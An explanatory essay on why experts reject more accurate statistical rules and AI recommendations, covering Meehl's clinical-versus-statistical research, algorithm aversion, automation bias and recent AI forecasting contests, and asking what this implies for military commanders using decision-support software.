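# When experts reject better algorithms, and what the evidence implies for military commanders

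## What it means for an expert to reject a better algorithm

Since the 1950s psychologists have compared expert judgement with simple statistical rules. The rules have usually matched or beaten the experts, yet experts often decline to use them. In 1968 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis using a patient's scores on a standard personality questionnaire. The rule was right about 70% of the time. The experts were free to follow it or try to improve on it, and their diagnoses were less accurate than the rule alone (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, 1993).

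Radiologists have done much the same with AI. In a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists knew that an AI system's probability scores were well calibrated, meaning that findings scored at 80% are present about 80% of the time. Many still overrode confident scores with less accurate judgements of their own, according to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). Radiologists working with the AI did so badly that Agarwal and colleagues recommended leaving many cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone. Goldberg's rule and the AI system are both algorithms in the broad sense common in this field, which covers any explicit procedure that turns data into a prediction or a recommendation.

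A commander, meaning an officer with authority to decide on the use of forces, faces the same choice whenever software ranks targets or recommends a course of action. Such software is called a decision-support system because it makes recommendations but leaves the decision to a person. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation. Overrides will reduce accuracy and possibly lead to deaths if commanders behave like Goldberg's experts, but pressing commanders to comply would be harmful if they have good reasons that Goldberg's experts lacked. Most of the evidence comes from clinicians, students and online volunteers, so its relevance to commanders depends largely on transfer, meaning whether a finding from one group, task and setting holds in another.

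### Collecting information and combining it

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, set out the central distinction in a 1954 book, separating the collection of information from the work of combining it into a forecast. His question was about the combining, which either a person or a formula can do. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, complain that critics kept confusing collecting with combining, as if the claim were that test scores are better data than interviews. A committee can combine test scores informally by discussing them, and a formula can include an interviewer's rating or a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn.

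A 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease by Hillel Einhorn shows that experts can observe useful information without combining it well. Pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the same pathologists' nine ratings did predict survival modestly. Dawes and colleagues conclude that the pathologists had seen useful information on the slides that was captured by the formula but not by their overall ratings.

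In clinical judgement, a person of any profession combines information informally, in their head. A general who reads the staff's reports and forms a view of what the enemy will do is using clinical judgement. Statistical prediction combines information by a fixed rule derived from past outcomes. Older papers call it actuarial, after insurers' tables. "Mechanical" is a broader term that covers any fixed rule. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives the example of a tax credit, which depends on hard thresholds of income and expenses and not on any rate of past events. In military software, a threat checklist that experienced officers wrote from memory is mechanical. It becomes statistical only when someone fits it to a record of what earlier contacts turned out to be, which makes the case for trusting it much stronger.

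Practitioners often reply that they use both the algorithm and their own judgment. Grove and Meehl answer that the two methods disagree in a sizeable share of cases, and that a dean's committee cannot both admit and reject the same applicant. A commander must likewise follow one or the other when they disagree about whether to strike.

### Four behaviours that look alike

An observer can see that an officer did not follow the software's recommendation, but not why. There are at least four possible reasons, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

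The most ordinary is advice discounting: giving too little weight to advice from any source, human or machine. Researchers measure it by asking for a first estimate, showing the advice, and then asking for a final estimate. The measure is

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an intelligence officer thinks a depot holds 40 vehicles, the software estimates 60, and the officer settles on 46. The officer has revised the estimate by 6, out of a difference of 20, so the weight given to the advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means that the officer ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the officer adopted it.

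When two estimates are independent and equally good, the best weight to give the adviser's is 0.5, a plain average, but people usually give less. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The average weight was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral, and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. The best weight rises with the quality of the adviser. If the errors are independent and unbiased, it equals the officer's error variance divided by the sum of the officer's and the adviser's. An algorithm whose typical error is half the officer's therefore deserves 0.8. An officer who gives it 0.5 looks reasonable by the usual benchmark but loses accuracy by underweighting the algorithm.

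*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists proposed causes for people discounting advice, including anchoring on their first estimate and seeing their own reasons but not the adviser's. Ignorance of the adviser's quality does not seem to fully explain this. In the experiments in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants got feedback after every trial, and in one experiment they also had explicit information about the adviser's attributes and their own. They still favoured their own judgement, and missed accuracy gains averaging 13%.

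Algorithm aversion is narrower than a general tendency to discount advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion* to describe choosing an inferior human forecaster over a superior algorithm. More generally, it means relying less on an algorithm than on a human source that is no more accurate. The officer at the depot gave the software's advice a weight of 0.3. If the officer would also have given 0.3 to a fellow analyst with the same estimate and the same record, the officer discounts advice from people and software alike. If the analyst would have got 0.5, the difference of 0.2 is algorithm aversion.

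In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical numerical advice, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or other people. They point out that when people choose between an algorithm's judgment and their own, researchers can't tell whether they distrust algorithms or trust themselves too much. The participants, who were mostly lay people, gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, which the researchers call "algorithm appreciation".

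An officer may also refuse to use an algorithm because nobody has shown that it works. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, note that writers have used the term "aversion" whether the algorithm is better than people, worse, or of unknown quality. Preferring the human looks like an error when the algorithm is better, but when its quality is unknown the preference might be right, and calling it a bias assumes that the algorithm is better. Earlier tests can also go out of date. Recht observes that statistical rules lose accuracy as the population changes, and that technology companies retrain theirs constantly while some medical risk scores stay the same for decades. A commander who receives a model trained on the last war's vehicles can reasonably ask whether it still works on current ones.

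An officer may also reject an algorithm on moral or legal grounds. They may accept that the software is more accurate and still believe that a person should decide whom to kill, or they may be under orders that reserve the decision to a person. Sunstein and Gaffe describe a similar reaction to algorithms in bail, asylum and sentencing decisions. They suspect that it is sometimes a moral rule of thumb, and they warn that if it is strongest in the gravest decisions, people will lose the most accuracy where accuracy matters most. They also expect that good data on performance could weaken it. That may be true when the objection rests on a hunch that the software misses something, but a commander who believes that somebody must answer for a killing has little reason to change their mind because the software makes fewer errors.

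### When a rejection is a mistake

Before calling a rejection a mistake, a critic has to show that the algorithm is more accurate on this kind of case, that it was designed for the same goal the expert has, and that the expert has no decisive information the algorithm lacks.

Most arguments start over whether the algorithm applies to "this kind of case." Clinicians have long objected that a formula from another hospital may not suit their own patients. Grove and Meehl grant that it will lose some accuracy in a new setting, but if it beat clinicians by 20% in several places, a loss of 10% would probably not bring it down to their level. Anyone in doubt can tally hits and misses over a few hundred cases. They also argue that if only one or two clinicians in a hundred beat the formula, a clinician who has kept no score has no grounds for claiming to be among them. This reply is strong for a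 clinic with a steady flow of patients, but weaker for an army that has not fought a comparable enemy in decades and may have no cases to tally.

The condition about goals is easier to overlook, because accuracy sounds like a neutral measure. Recht gives a short derivation that shows otherwise. Sort past cases into groups with identical data, and let q be the share of a group in which the event happened. Let S(p, y) be the penalty for predicting p when the outcome is y, with y equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The average penalty in the group is

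q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

and the best prediction is whichever p makes this smallest. It depends on the past rate and on the penalty, and on nothing else. Recht's name for this is metrical determinism: whoever chooses the score has already chosen the best procedure.

The best call can change with the penalty for each kind of error. Suppose that 20 of 100 past radar contacts with a certain signature were attacks. If all errors count equally, the best call is "no attack", which is wrong 20 times, against 80 for "attack". If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the total penalty is 200 for "no attack" and 80 for "attack". With those penalties, a base commander is right to sound the alarm even if software that minimises the number of wrong calls predicts "no attack".

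An expert may know a rare, decisive fact that the algorithm does not include. Psychologists call this a broken-leg case, after an example of Meehl's. A formula gives a professor a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday, but a researcher then learns that the professor has broken a leg and is in a hip cast. Everyone agrees that the researcher should override the formula. A military equivalent would be a convoy that matches the pattern of an ammunition run, when a liaison officer has just watched refugees climb into the trucks.

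Experts believe they see broken legs, the exceptions that justify overriding a rule, far more often than they do. Grove and Meehl argue this arithmetically, and a small example shows how. Suppose an expert and a rule each make the same 100 yes-or-no forecasts, and the expert overrides the rule on 20. They score the same on the other 80, and on each of the 20 exactly one of them is right, so the expert beats the rule only by being right on more than 10 of the overrides. Since experts in the comparative studies have rarely beaten the rule, their overrides cannot in general have been right more often than wrong.

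That judgment covers overrides as a whole, and some of them may still be sound. Many disagreements arise because the expert weighs ordinary facts inconsistently, rather than because of a special fact, and Grove and Meehl concede that these could outweigh a smaller number of good broken-leg overrides. If so, persuading experts to give up only their deliberate overrides could make them less accurate. In 1996, they knew of no study that had tested this. If research supported the idea, they would have experts set a high threshold for overriding. The hip cast easily meets it, because both the fact and its consequence are nearly certain.

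How much a study can prove also depends on what information the expert and the rule each had. Dawes and colleagues found that in the great majority of comparisons, the expert had all the information the rule had, and sometimes more. If the rule still does better, missing information can't explain the expert's worse performance. But if an expert with extra information does better, the reason could be either judgement or the extra information. In war, the commander and the software will often each have information the other lacks. The commander may have an informant's report that never reached the database, while the software has processed hours of video that no one has watched. Dawes and colleagues regard such comparisons as particularly difficult to interpret.

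### The opposite error

Experts can also make the opposite mistake of over-relying on automated recommendations, which Romeo and Conti (2025) call automation bias in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. This includes following a machine's output when it is wrong and failing to act because the machine gave no warning.

The depot example shows how the same group can both under-use an algorithm and over-rely on it. An officer who moves from 40 to 46 on advice of 60 ends up 14 too low if the depot really holds 60, and 6 too high if it holds 40, in which case the original estimate was correct. An officer who gives every recommendation the same modest weight will make both errors, and urging that officer to trust the software more, or less, only reduces one error by increasing the other. A way to tell good recommendations from bad ones would help.

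In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists to read eight chest X-rays each. Every X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was correct in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but the researchers told some of the radiologists that an AI system had produced them. The radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but wrong advice reduced their accuracy similarly under either label. This suggests over-reliance on advice in general more than special deference to machines. Of the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, but every participant received advice, so the experiment cannot show how many would have erred without it.

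The low ratings may not be robust either. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up with the same materials, found no convincing evidence in the ratings of aversion to AI advice or appreciation of it. So if officers said in a survey that they distrust software, that would be weak evidence that they would resist its advice.

### From identifying a target to choosing a campaign plan

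Meehl's claim, as Recht restates it, applies when a question has a small set of possible answers, a machine can read the data, the forecaster's success is measured by averaging over many cases, and the future resembles the past. Some command decisions meet these conditions much better than others.

Algorithms are best suited to identification. Whether a vehicle in an image is a tank or a lorry has few possible answers, there may be thousands of earlier images to learn from, and someone can often check afterwards what the vehicle was. Approving a single strike involves similar forecasts, such as whether the weapon will hit and how many people are in the building. It also requires a judgement about whether the target is worth the expected harm, which data on past outcomes can't settle. An officer could sensibly defer to an algorithm on the forecasts and still make that judgement personally.

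Directing a battle is harder to fit. The options may still be few (commit the reserve now, or wait), but the enemy adapts to any pattern a rule relies on, and each move changes the situation for the next. Even afterwards, staff may disagree about which decision produced the result.

A campaign plan is even less like the tasks on which algorithms have beaten experts. Someone has to invent the options before anyone can rank them, the goals are partly political and can change during the war, and few past campaigns are similar enough to compare. Meehl himself thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. Probably no one could show that an algorithm plans campaigns better, so it is unclear what rejecting a better one would mean. But a campaign plan also rests on narrower forecasts, such as how long a port will take to clear or what share of the trucks will break down in a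 month. A commander who overrules a well-tested formula on one of these forecasts, with no special knowledge of the port or the trucks, is in the same position as Goldberg's experts.

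## How expert judgement and statistical rules compare in accuracy

In the earliest known comparison, the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board in the 1920s to predict which prisoners would violate parole. He chose 21 factors, including age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, and gave each man one point for every factor in his favour. Two prison psychiatrists sorted the men into likely violators, unlikely violators and uncertain cases. Recht reports that, of the men the two psychiatrists expected to keep parole, 85% and 80% respectively did so, compared with 86% of the men with ten or more points. Of the men they expected to violate it, 30% and 51% did, compared with 51% of the men with fewer than ten points. The score also gave a forecast for every man, while the psychiatrists left many undecided.

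Grove and Meehl describe the study a little differently. They report that it covered 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three prisons, and that three psychiatrists predicted success slightly better than the score did but failure much worse. The original table, which the sociologist Karl Schuessler reprinted, covers 1,000 men. Only one of the 68 men with 16 or more points violated parole, while 19 of the 25 men with four or fewer did. But 715 of the 1,000 men kept parole, so predicting success for everyone would have been right 71.5% of the time, and the ten-point cut-off raises that only to 72.2%. The score was therefore useful for ranking men by risk, but its yes-or-no forecasts were barely more accurate than predicting success for everyone. The psychiatrists still had no clear advantage over it.

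By 1954 Meehl had found about 20 comparisons of expert judgement with statistical rules. In one from 1943, Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of students' first-year grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test score and high school grades. The counsellors had this information too, plus an eight-page personal form, personality and interest tests, and an interview with each student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women, and less accurate for men.

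In a 1941 study, Wittman compared psychiatrists' predictions of how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy with predictions from a 30-item scale. Some of the items were clinical impressions, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character, and Wittman chose the weights by judgement, drawing on earlier studies. Across 343 patients, the scale's predictions were right for about 81% and the psychiatrists' for about 45%. Grove and Meehl suspect that the 45% overstates the psychiatrists' accuracy, because hospital staff also judged the patients' outcomes.

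In all of the roughly 20 studies Meehl reviewed, the statistical method did at least as well as the experts. Meehl had counted one as a win for the experts, but a critic soon showed that its statistics were inflated and that it should count as a tie.

### Two surveys of the literature

In 2000 William Grove and four colleagues published a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of research dating back to the 1920s. They included studies that predicted something about health or human behaviour and reported the accuracy of at least one human judgement and one mechanical rule for the same individuals. The predicted outcomes included medical diagnoses, bankruptcies and adjustment to military life. They excluded studies in which only the clinicians could skip hard cases, or in which each side had information the other lacked. This left 136 studies with 617 comparisons. In most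 of them the clinicians had more information than the rule, and they never had less.

For either side to win a study, the difference had to reach 0.1 on a common scale. Grove and Meehl explain that this is the gap between being right 50% and 60% of the time. The scale stretches near the top, so for someone who is right 90% of the time, a gap of about five points is enough. The rule won 64 studies (47%), the experts won 8 (6%), and the other 64 (47%) were roughly ties. Recht gives almost the same shares from the version published in 2000, and adds that when the rules won, they often won by a lot.

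Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 56 years of research on statistical rules, leaving out other mechanical ones. According to Recht, the rule did better in 52% of the 48 predictions they compiled, the clinicians did better in 10%, and there was no real difference in 38%.

Grove had hoped to find the fields in which experts do better. The eight studies in which experts were more accurate had no obvious feature in common, such as subject or profession. Grove and Meehl attributed these results to chance and to the experts' extra information. That is plausible, though eight studies are too few to reveal much of a pattern even if one exists. Experience and years of training made little or no difference to how accurate experts were compared with the rules, which counts against expecting senior people to do better than the average participant.

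Grove and Meehl would count the ties in the rule's favour because rules are usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But an expert who ignored the rule in one of the 64 tied studies would have lost little or no accuracy. Rejecting the rule therefore meant rejecting a more accurate method in about half of the studies, and an equally accurate but cheaper one in most of the rest. Someone who doesn't know which group their own task falls into still has reason to use the rule, because the experts were so rarely more accurate.

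### Why even crude rules do well

Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that statistical rules don't owe their success to careful fitting. The paper examines improper linear models, which add up several predictors using weights that nobody has optimised, such as guesses or equal weights.

The main example comes from the psychology department of the University of Oregon, where the faculty rated 111 graduate students some time after admitting them. The admissions committee's average ratings of these students correlated at 0.19 with the later ratings, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula with fitted weights for test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38 on students outside the sample used to fit it. Giving the three predictors equal weights produced 0.48. The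 committee's figure comes from only 23 of the students, all of whom the committee had chosen to admit, which tends to shrink such correlations. The exact size of the gap is therefore unreliable, but Dawes found the same ordering throughout the literature.

Equal weights can beat fitted ones because fitting picks up chance patterns in the sample. Dawes puts the break-even point at about 15 or 20 cases per predictor. Weights also matter less than people think. If two predictors on a common scale correlate at 0.5, a score that counts one of them double correlates at 0.98 with a score that counts them equally, so the two scores rank people almost identically. Without a common scale, the predictor with the widest spread of numbers dominates the sum, which may be why Grove and Meehl report that simple sums of raw scores did worse than properly weighted formulas in the meta-analysis.

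The best evidence on why people do worse than a simple formula given the same information comes from a procedure that Dawes calls bootstrapping. A researcher builds a formula that predicts an expert's judgements rather than the outcomes, then uses it in the expert's place. The formula captures only how the expert weighs the information, yet it is usually more accurate than the expert. When graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades from ten measures, the formula built from each judge's predictions was more accurate than that judge. Goldberg found the same for 26 of 29 clinicians who were distinguishing neurosis from psychosis.

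Dawes knew of one published exception to the finding that formulas built from experts' judgements are more accurate than the experts themselves. In a 1976 study by Libby, 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and the formulas built from their judgements were right 72% of the time. Goldberg then rescaled some badly skewed financial ratios and found that 72% of the formulas beat their loan officers. The result depended on a technical choice that Goldberg made after seeing the data, so the study probably doesn't settle which was more accurate.

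The formula removes the expert's inconsistency. An expert who reads the same file on two different days often gives two different answers, because of mood, tiredness or the file they read just before. If an expert's two sets of ratings of the same files correlate at 0.64, random variation has reduced the correlation between the ratings and the outcomes to 0.8 (the square root of 0.64) of what a perfectly consistent version of the same expert would achieve.

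Dawes still gives experts the important job of choosing the predictors and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome. Chess grandmasters consider no more moves than lesser experts do, but they know which moves to consider. This gives some support to using a threat checklist that experienced officers have written from memory. Even without a record of past contacts to fit it to, a simple count of warning signs might well predict better than the same officers' overall impressions, if they picked the right signs. Checking whether they had would still require data on outcomes.

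### What follows from scoring by the average

Recht argues that the studies' results were almost inevitable once everyone agreed to judge forecasters by their average score. His argument extends metrical determinism from one group of identical cases to a whole population.

Two people with identical records, such as the same 21 factors, must receive the same forecast, since nothing in the data separates them. The overall score is therefore

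average penalty = sum over all groups of (group's share of cases × average penalty within the group)

A forecast for one group has no effect on the penalty in any other, so the best overall method is the one that does best in each group separately. A common penalty is the squared difference between the forecast p and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, which forecasters call the Brier score. In a group with outcome rate q, the average penalty is then

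q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Nobody can reduce the term q(1 − q) without more information. The term (p − q)² is zero only when the forecast, p, equals the group's outcome rate, q.

This algebra also shows how much inconsistency increases the penalty. Suppose that 30 of 100 men with identical records violate parole. Forecasting 0.3 for all of them gives a penalty of 0.21. An expert who says 0.1 for half of them and 0.5 for the other half, for reasons unrelated to what the men later do, gets 0.25. The expert's forecasts are right on average, but they score no better than a forecast of 0.5 for every man, which requires no knowledge of parole.

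A real rule can fall short of this ideal because the group's rate is known only afterwards, so a forecaster has to estimate it from past cases. Grove and Meehl note that ten yes-or-no facts already create 1,024 possible groups, so in most files many groups would hold a handful of cases or none. An additive score such as Burgess's avoids this problem by assuming that each factor's effect doesn't depend on the others, which may be wrong. Recht adds that a rule can fail because it has too few inputs, too many, or useless ones, or because data are missing. The algebra shows that the ideal forecaster is a statistical rule, but the evidence that imperfect rules come close enough to that ideal to beat people comes from the comparative studies.

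The argument also depends on Meehl's conditions: there are few possible answers, the data are machine-readable, predictions are scored by their average performance, and the future resembles the past. Recht observes that when the future doesn't resemble the past, experts can't predict it reliably either.

Of these assumptions, people most often resent the one about averages, since a patient cares about one case and not the mean. But for anyone who makes the same kind of decision hundreds of times, the average error rate determines how many people they misjudge. The assumption is less natural for decisions made only once, and how far war meets any of these conditions is a large question in itself.

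### What an override has to achieve

The algebra allows for an expert who knows something that is missing from the record. In Meehl's broken-leg case, learning about the hip cast shows that one person can't go to the cinema, although he had looked the same as others who can. Each such fact may be rare, but Grove and Meehl concede that there may be a great many different ones, which together affect a sizeable share of cases.

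Whether overrides help is then a matter of counting. Take a rule that is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an expert who reverses it in 20 of them. If the rule was right in 12 of those 20, the expert has turned 12 correct answers into errors and 8 errors into correct answers. Accuracy falls from 80 to 76. In general,

new accuracy = old accuracy + errors corrected − correct answers spoiled

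so overriding helps only in cases where the rule is wrong more than half the time.

This is a hard standard, and the expert in the example fails it despite having real skill. The rule was wrong in 20% of all cases but in 40% of the cases the expert overrode, so the expert was twice as good as chance at finding its mistakes. Twenty random overrides would have cut accuracy to 68%. With eight successes to remember, such an expert might sincerely believe that the overrides were working. Grove and Meehl quote the nineteenth-century logician Jevons on this habit: "men mark where they hit, and not where they miss".

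The more accurate a rule is, the harder it is for an expert to improve on it by overriding it. A rule that is right in 95 of 100 cases makes only five errors. An expert who overrides it 20 times will replace at least 15 correct answers with wrong ones, and so will get at most 85 cases right, even if the other five overrides correct all the rule's errors. People who learned when to override a rule by working with a poor one would need to override a good one far less often.

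An expert's doubts can be useful even when they are too weak to justify overriding the rule. In the example, when the expert is uneasy, the rule has a 60% chance of being right rather than 80%. That might be a good reason to look again, or to wait for another drone to pass over, if there is time.

The threshold of one half also assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose hitting the wrong building is ten times as bad as wrongly calling off a strike. An officer should then call off a recommended strike whenever the chance that the recommendation is wrong is more than one in eleven. If the software already weights the errors this way, an officer who does so again will be too cautious.

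Grove and Meehl had to infer from the overall results that overrides fail, because the clinicians in a typical study never saw the rule's prediction. Records of judges and hiring managers who overruled an algorithm after seeing its output are a more direct test.

### The experts' other objections

Clinicians have made many objections besides broken legs, and Grove and Meehl answer them in detail. The oldest is that every person is unique. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. In his view, that delinquent's chance is either 0% or 100%, and we would know which if we knew all the causes. Recht cites the epidemiologist Bradford Hill's reply that if each patient really were unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients would be useless too.

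Grove and Meehl also use an example to show that odds matter even when someone will act only once. A prisoner is forced to play Russian roulette once and must choose between two revolvers, one with one live round in its six chambers and the other with five. Everyone knows to pick the revolver with one round.

The example works because the prisoner knows the odds. Often it's unclear which odds apply, and Grove and Meehl admit that this is a difficulty. They illustrate it with Meehl's own chance of dying within a year, which depends on whether he is counted as a man of 75, a man of 75 with a damaged heart valve, or one who also walks five miles a day. Each figure is correct for its own group. Narrower groups fit the person better but contain fewer cases, and no formula determines how narrow the group should be. People who estimate the odds in their heads have the same problem but usually don't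 notice it.

Other clinicians say that the important information is qualitative and so can't be handled mathematically. Grove and Meehl reply that people can code anything they can write down, if only by counting how often informants call a boy aggressive. They accept that coding loses some of the flavour of a case history. But clinicians in most of the studies had all of that qualitative information and still did not predict better than the statistical rules.

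They answer the objection that it is unethical to use a formula without local validation by pointing out that clinicians rely every day on experience that nobody has validated. They call clinical experience "a prestigious synonym for anecdotal evidence". This is a fair reply to someone choosing between the formula and clinical experience, but it doesn't show that the formula will work.

Some critics object that statistical prediction treats people as objects. In medicine this objection seems wrong, because a doctor who picks penicillin based on trial results can still be kind when talking to the patient. That answer is much weaker for a decision to kill somebody, because there may be no later conversation in which to show respect.

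Grove and Meehl's weakest reply seems to be the one about action. Clinicians say that they want to change what will happen, not merely predict it. Grove and Meehl answer that choosing any treatment, or choosing to do nothing, depends on predicting its effects. This is true, but a rule that is excellent at forecasting who will do badly can still be a poor guide to what to do about it, because a table of past outcomes shows what happened under the decisions made at the time. If doctors gave a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the table may show that people who took it died more often, even if the drug helped every one of them.

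### From parole tables to geopolitical forecasts

Burgess needed someone to turn each prisoner's file into 21 points. Recht notes that in 1986 Meehl still thought machines could barely read printed characters. Large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, can now process whole medical records. They can also search the news and estimate the probability of events for which no one has compiled a table, such as two governments signing a ceasefire by June.

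Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a regular contest between AI systems ("bots") and professional human forecasters. In its spring 2026 round, a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, drawn from a pool covering subjects such as geopolitics, elections, economics and nuclear risk. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, and used each team's median as its forecast on yes-or-no questions. The professionals led by 1.25 points per question, down from 20.03 a year earlier, on a scale where zero means that the teams did equally well.

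By the summer, the professionals' lead over the bots had almost disappeared. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts it at 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935, which means that a gap at least this large would occur about 93% of the time if the two teams were equally good. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten individual places, down from nine in the spring.

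Other comparisons have produced similar results. The ForecastBench test compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Some of the questions come from data series, including one on armed conflict, and software predictably does well on these because it can look up base rates. Others come from prediction markets and often concern novel, one-off events. A system from the company Cassi AI now ranks above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. The superforecasters last gave predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

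These results matter for Meehl's claim because one-off political events were the standard example of what a statistical table could not handle. Algorithms can now match skilled people on a much wider range of questions than they could in 1954. The people they are compared with are also more skilled, since Metaculus and ForecastBench use forecasters with proven records, while Meehl's studies tested ordinary practitioners. An analyst or officer who has never tracked the accuracy of their own forecasts has little reason to expect to do better than these forecasters, at least when working from public information.

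These contests keep some of the old conditions, since every question has a fixed set of answers or a number to estimate, a deadline and a rule for deciding who was right, and the score is an average. In the spring round the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but Metaculus found that the bots won many of theirs by larger margins, which brought the averages close together. The contests also test collecting information and combining it at the same time, so a bot may do well because it reads more news than a person can rather than because it weighs the news better. In Grove's meta-analysis, by contrast, the rules never had more information than the clinicians.

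It would also be a mistake to trust a particular system just because the best ones do well. Wilson combined all 274 bots in the summer contest into a single team, which finished 12.08 points behind the professionals. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI released in 2024, predicted whether conflict would escalate in 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland. It never predicted escalation, so it missed all five escalations that occurred, including Israel's in October 2023. A logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, caught all five using eleven numbers from the preceding period, without the country's name.

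The regression gave five correct warnings, but its reported score implies that it also raised about 17 false alarms. It therefore got about 103 of the 120 cases right, while GPT-4o, which answered "no" every time, got 115. The regression is still the better tool, but only because missing a war is so much worse than a false alarm.

The biggest remaining gap concerns the clinicians' point about action. A commander usually needs to know whether the enemy will counterattack if the brigade crosses the river tonight, and what will happen if it waits instead. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls questions of the form "if X, then what?" conditional forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement and think the best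 human forecasters are still ahead.

Even a good conditional forecast may not show what an action causes. If brigades usually cross rivers when the enemy is already retreating, few counterattacks will follow crossings, whether or not the crossings prevent any. Researchers at the institute are studying this problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and watch what follows. No one can replay a real decision this way, so checking an AI system's advice about a choice between two plans is much harder than checking its forecast of an election.

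## Laboratory experiments on whether people avoid algorithms

Writers on statistical prediction had offered many explanations for why people resist it, including that people want perfect forecasts, think a formula can't learn, or find it dehumanising. Dietvorst and colleagues complained that most of this writing rested on anecdote. In 2015 they published five studies of one explanation, that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

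### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

In Study 1, 361 people, mostly young adults, played the part of an admissions officer in a laboratory at the Wharton business school. They forecast how well real MBA students had done, as a percentile of their class, from application data such as test scores, interview ratings and work experience. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same data. Participants had no information that the model lacked, so there were no broken-leg cases to justify ignoring it.

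The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate each one was. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts beside the true results, and a third saw both the model's forecasts and their own. A control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for all of the next ten students. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

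The other studies changed parts of this design. In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both sets of practice results, and the researchers varied how the bonus worked. In Studies 3a and 3b, 410 and 1,036 online workers did a different task, ranking American states by how many airline passengers departed from them. In Study 4, 354 people chose between the model and an earlier participant, so their own ability was not at stake.

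The model's forecasts were better throughout. In the MBA task, they correlated at 0.53 with the students' results, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. In the airline task, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.69. Yet in all four studies that made the comparison, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Across the five studies, 741 people saw the model's results beside a human's, and for 610 of them the model had the smaller average error. Even these 610 were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. Seeing the human's errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human.

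The reported test statistics imply that seeing both sets of results cut the share choosing the model by roughly 40 percentage points in Study 1 and 24 in Study 4, but by only about 13 and 16 in the two airline studies. The model's advantage was much easier to see in the airline task, where participants missed by about eight ranks on average and the model by about four. In Study 1, the average miss was 27 percentiles for participants and 23 for the model. Someone who guessed the 50th percentile for every student would miss by about 25, if the students were spread evenly. The model's forecasts were close enough to count toward the bonus about 18% of the time, and the participants' forecasts about 14%. Over 15 practice forecasts, that is a difference of less than one successful forecast, which many people could easily have missed.

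The aversion was therefore strongest where the algorithm's superiority was hardest to notice and ignoring it cost the least. The airline studies also differed in using online workers and a single paid forecast, so the comparison isn't clean, but it gives some reason to expect that a large and obvious advantage would weaken the aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues agree that people would stick with an algorithm after seeing it err if its lead were large enough, though they doubt that real algorithms often have a bigger lead than theirs did.

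### Does the effect replicate?

Study 3b repeated Study 3a with more than twice as many people. The researchers had found weaker results in similar studies before 3a and wanted to check that its result wasn't due to chance. They found the effect again. When they counted only people who had seen the model outperform the human, the drop was statistically significant in Studies 1, 3b and 4 but not in 3a (p = 0.11).

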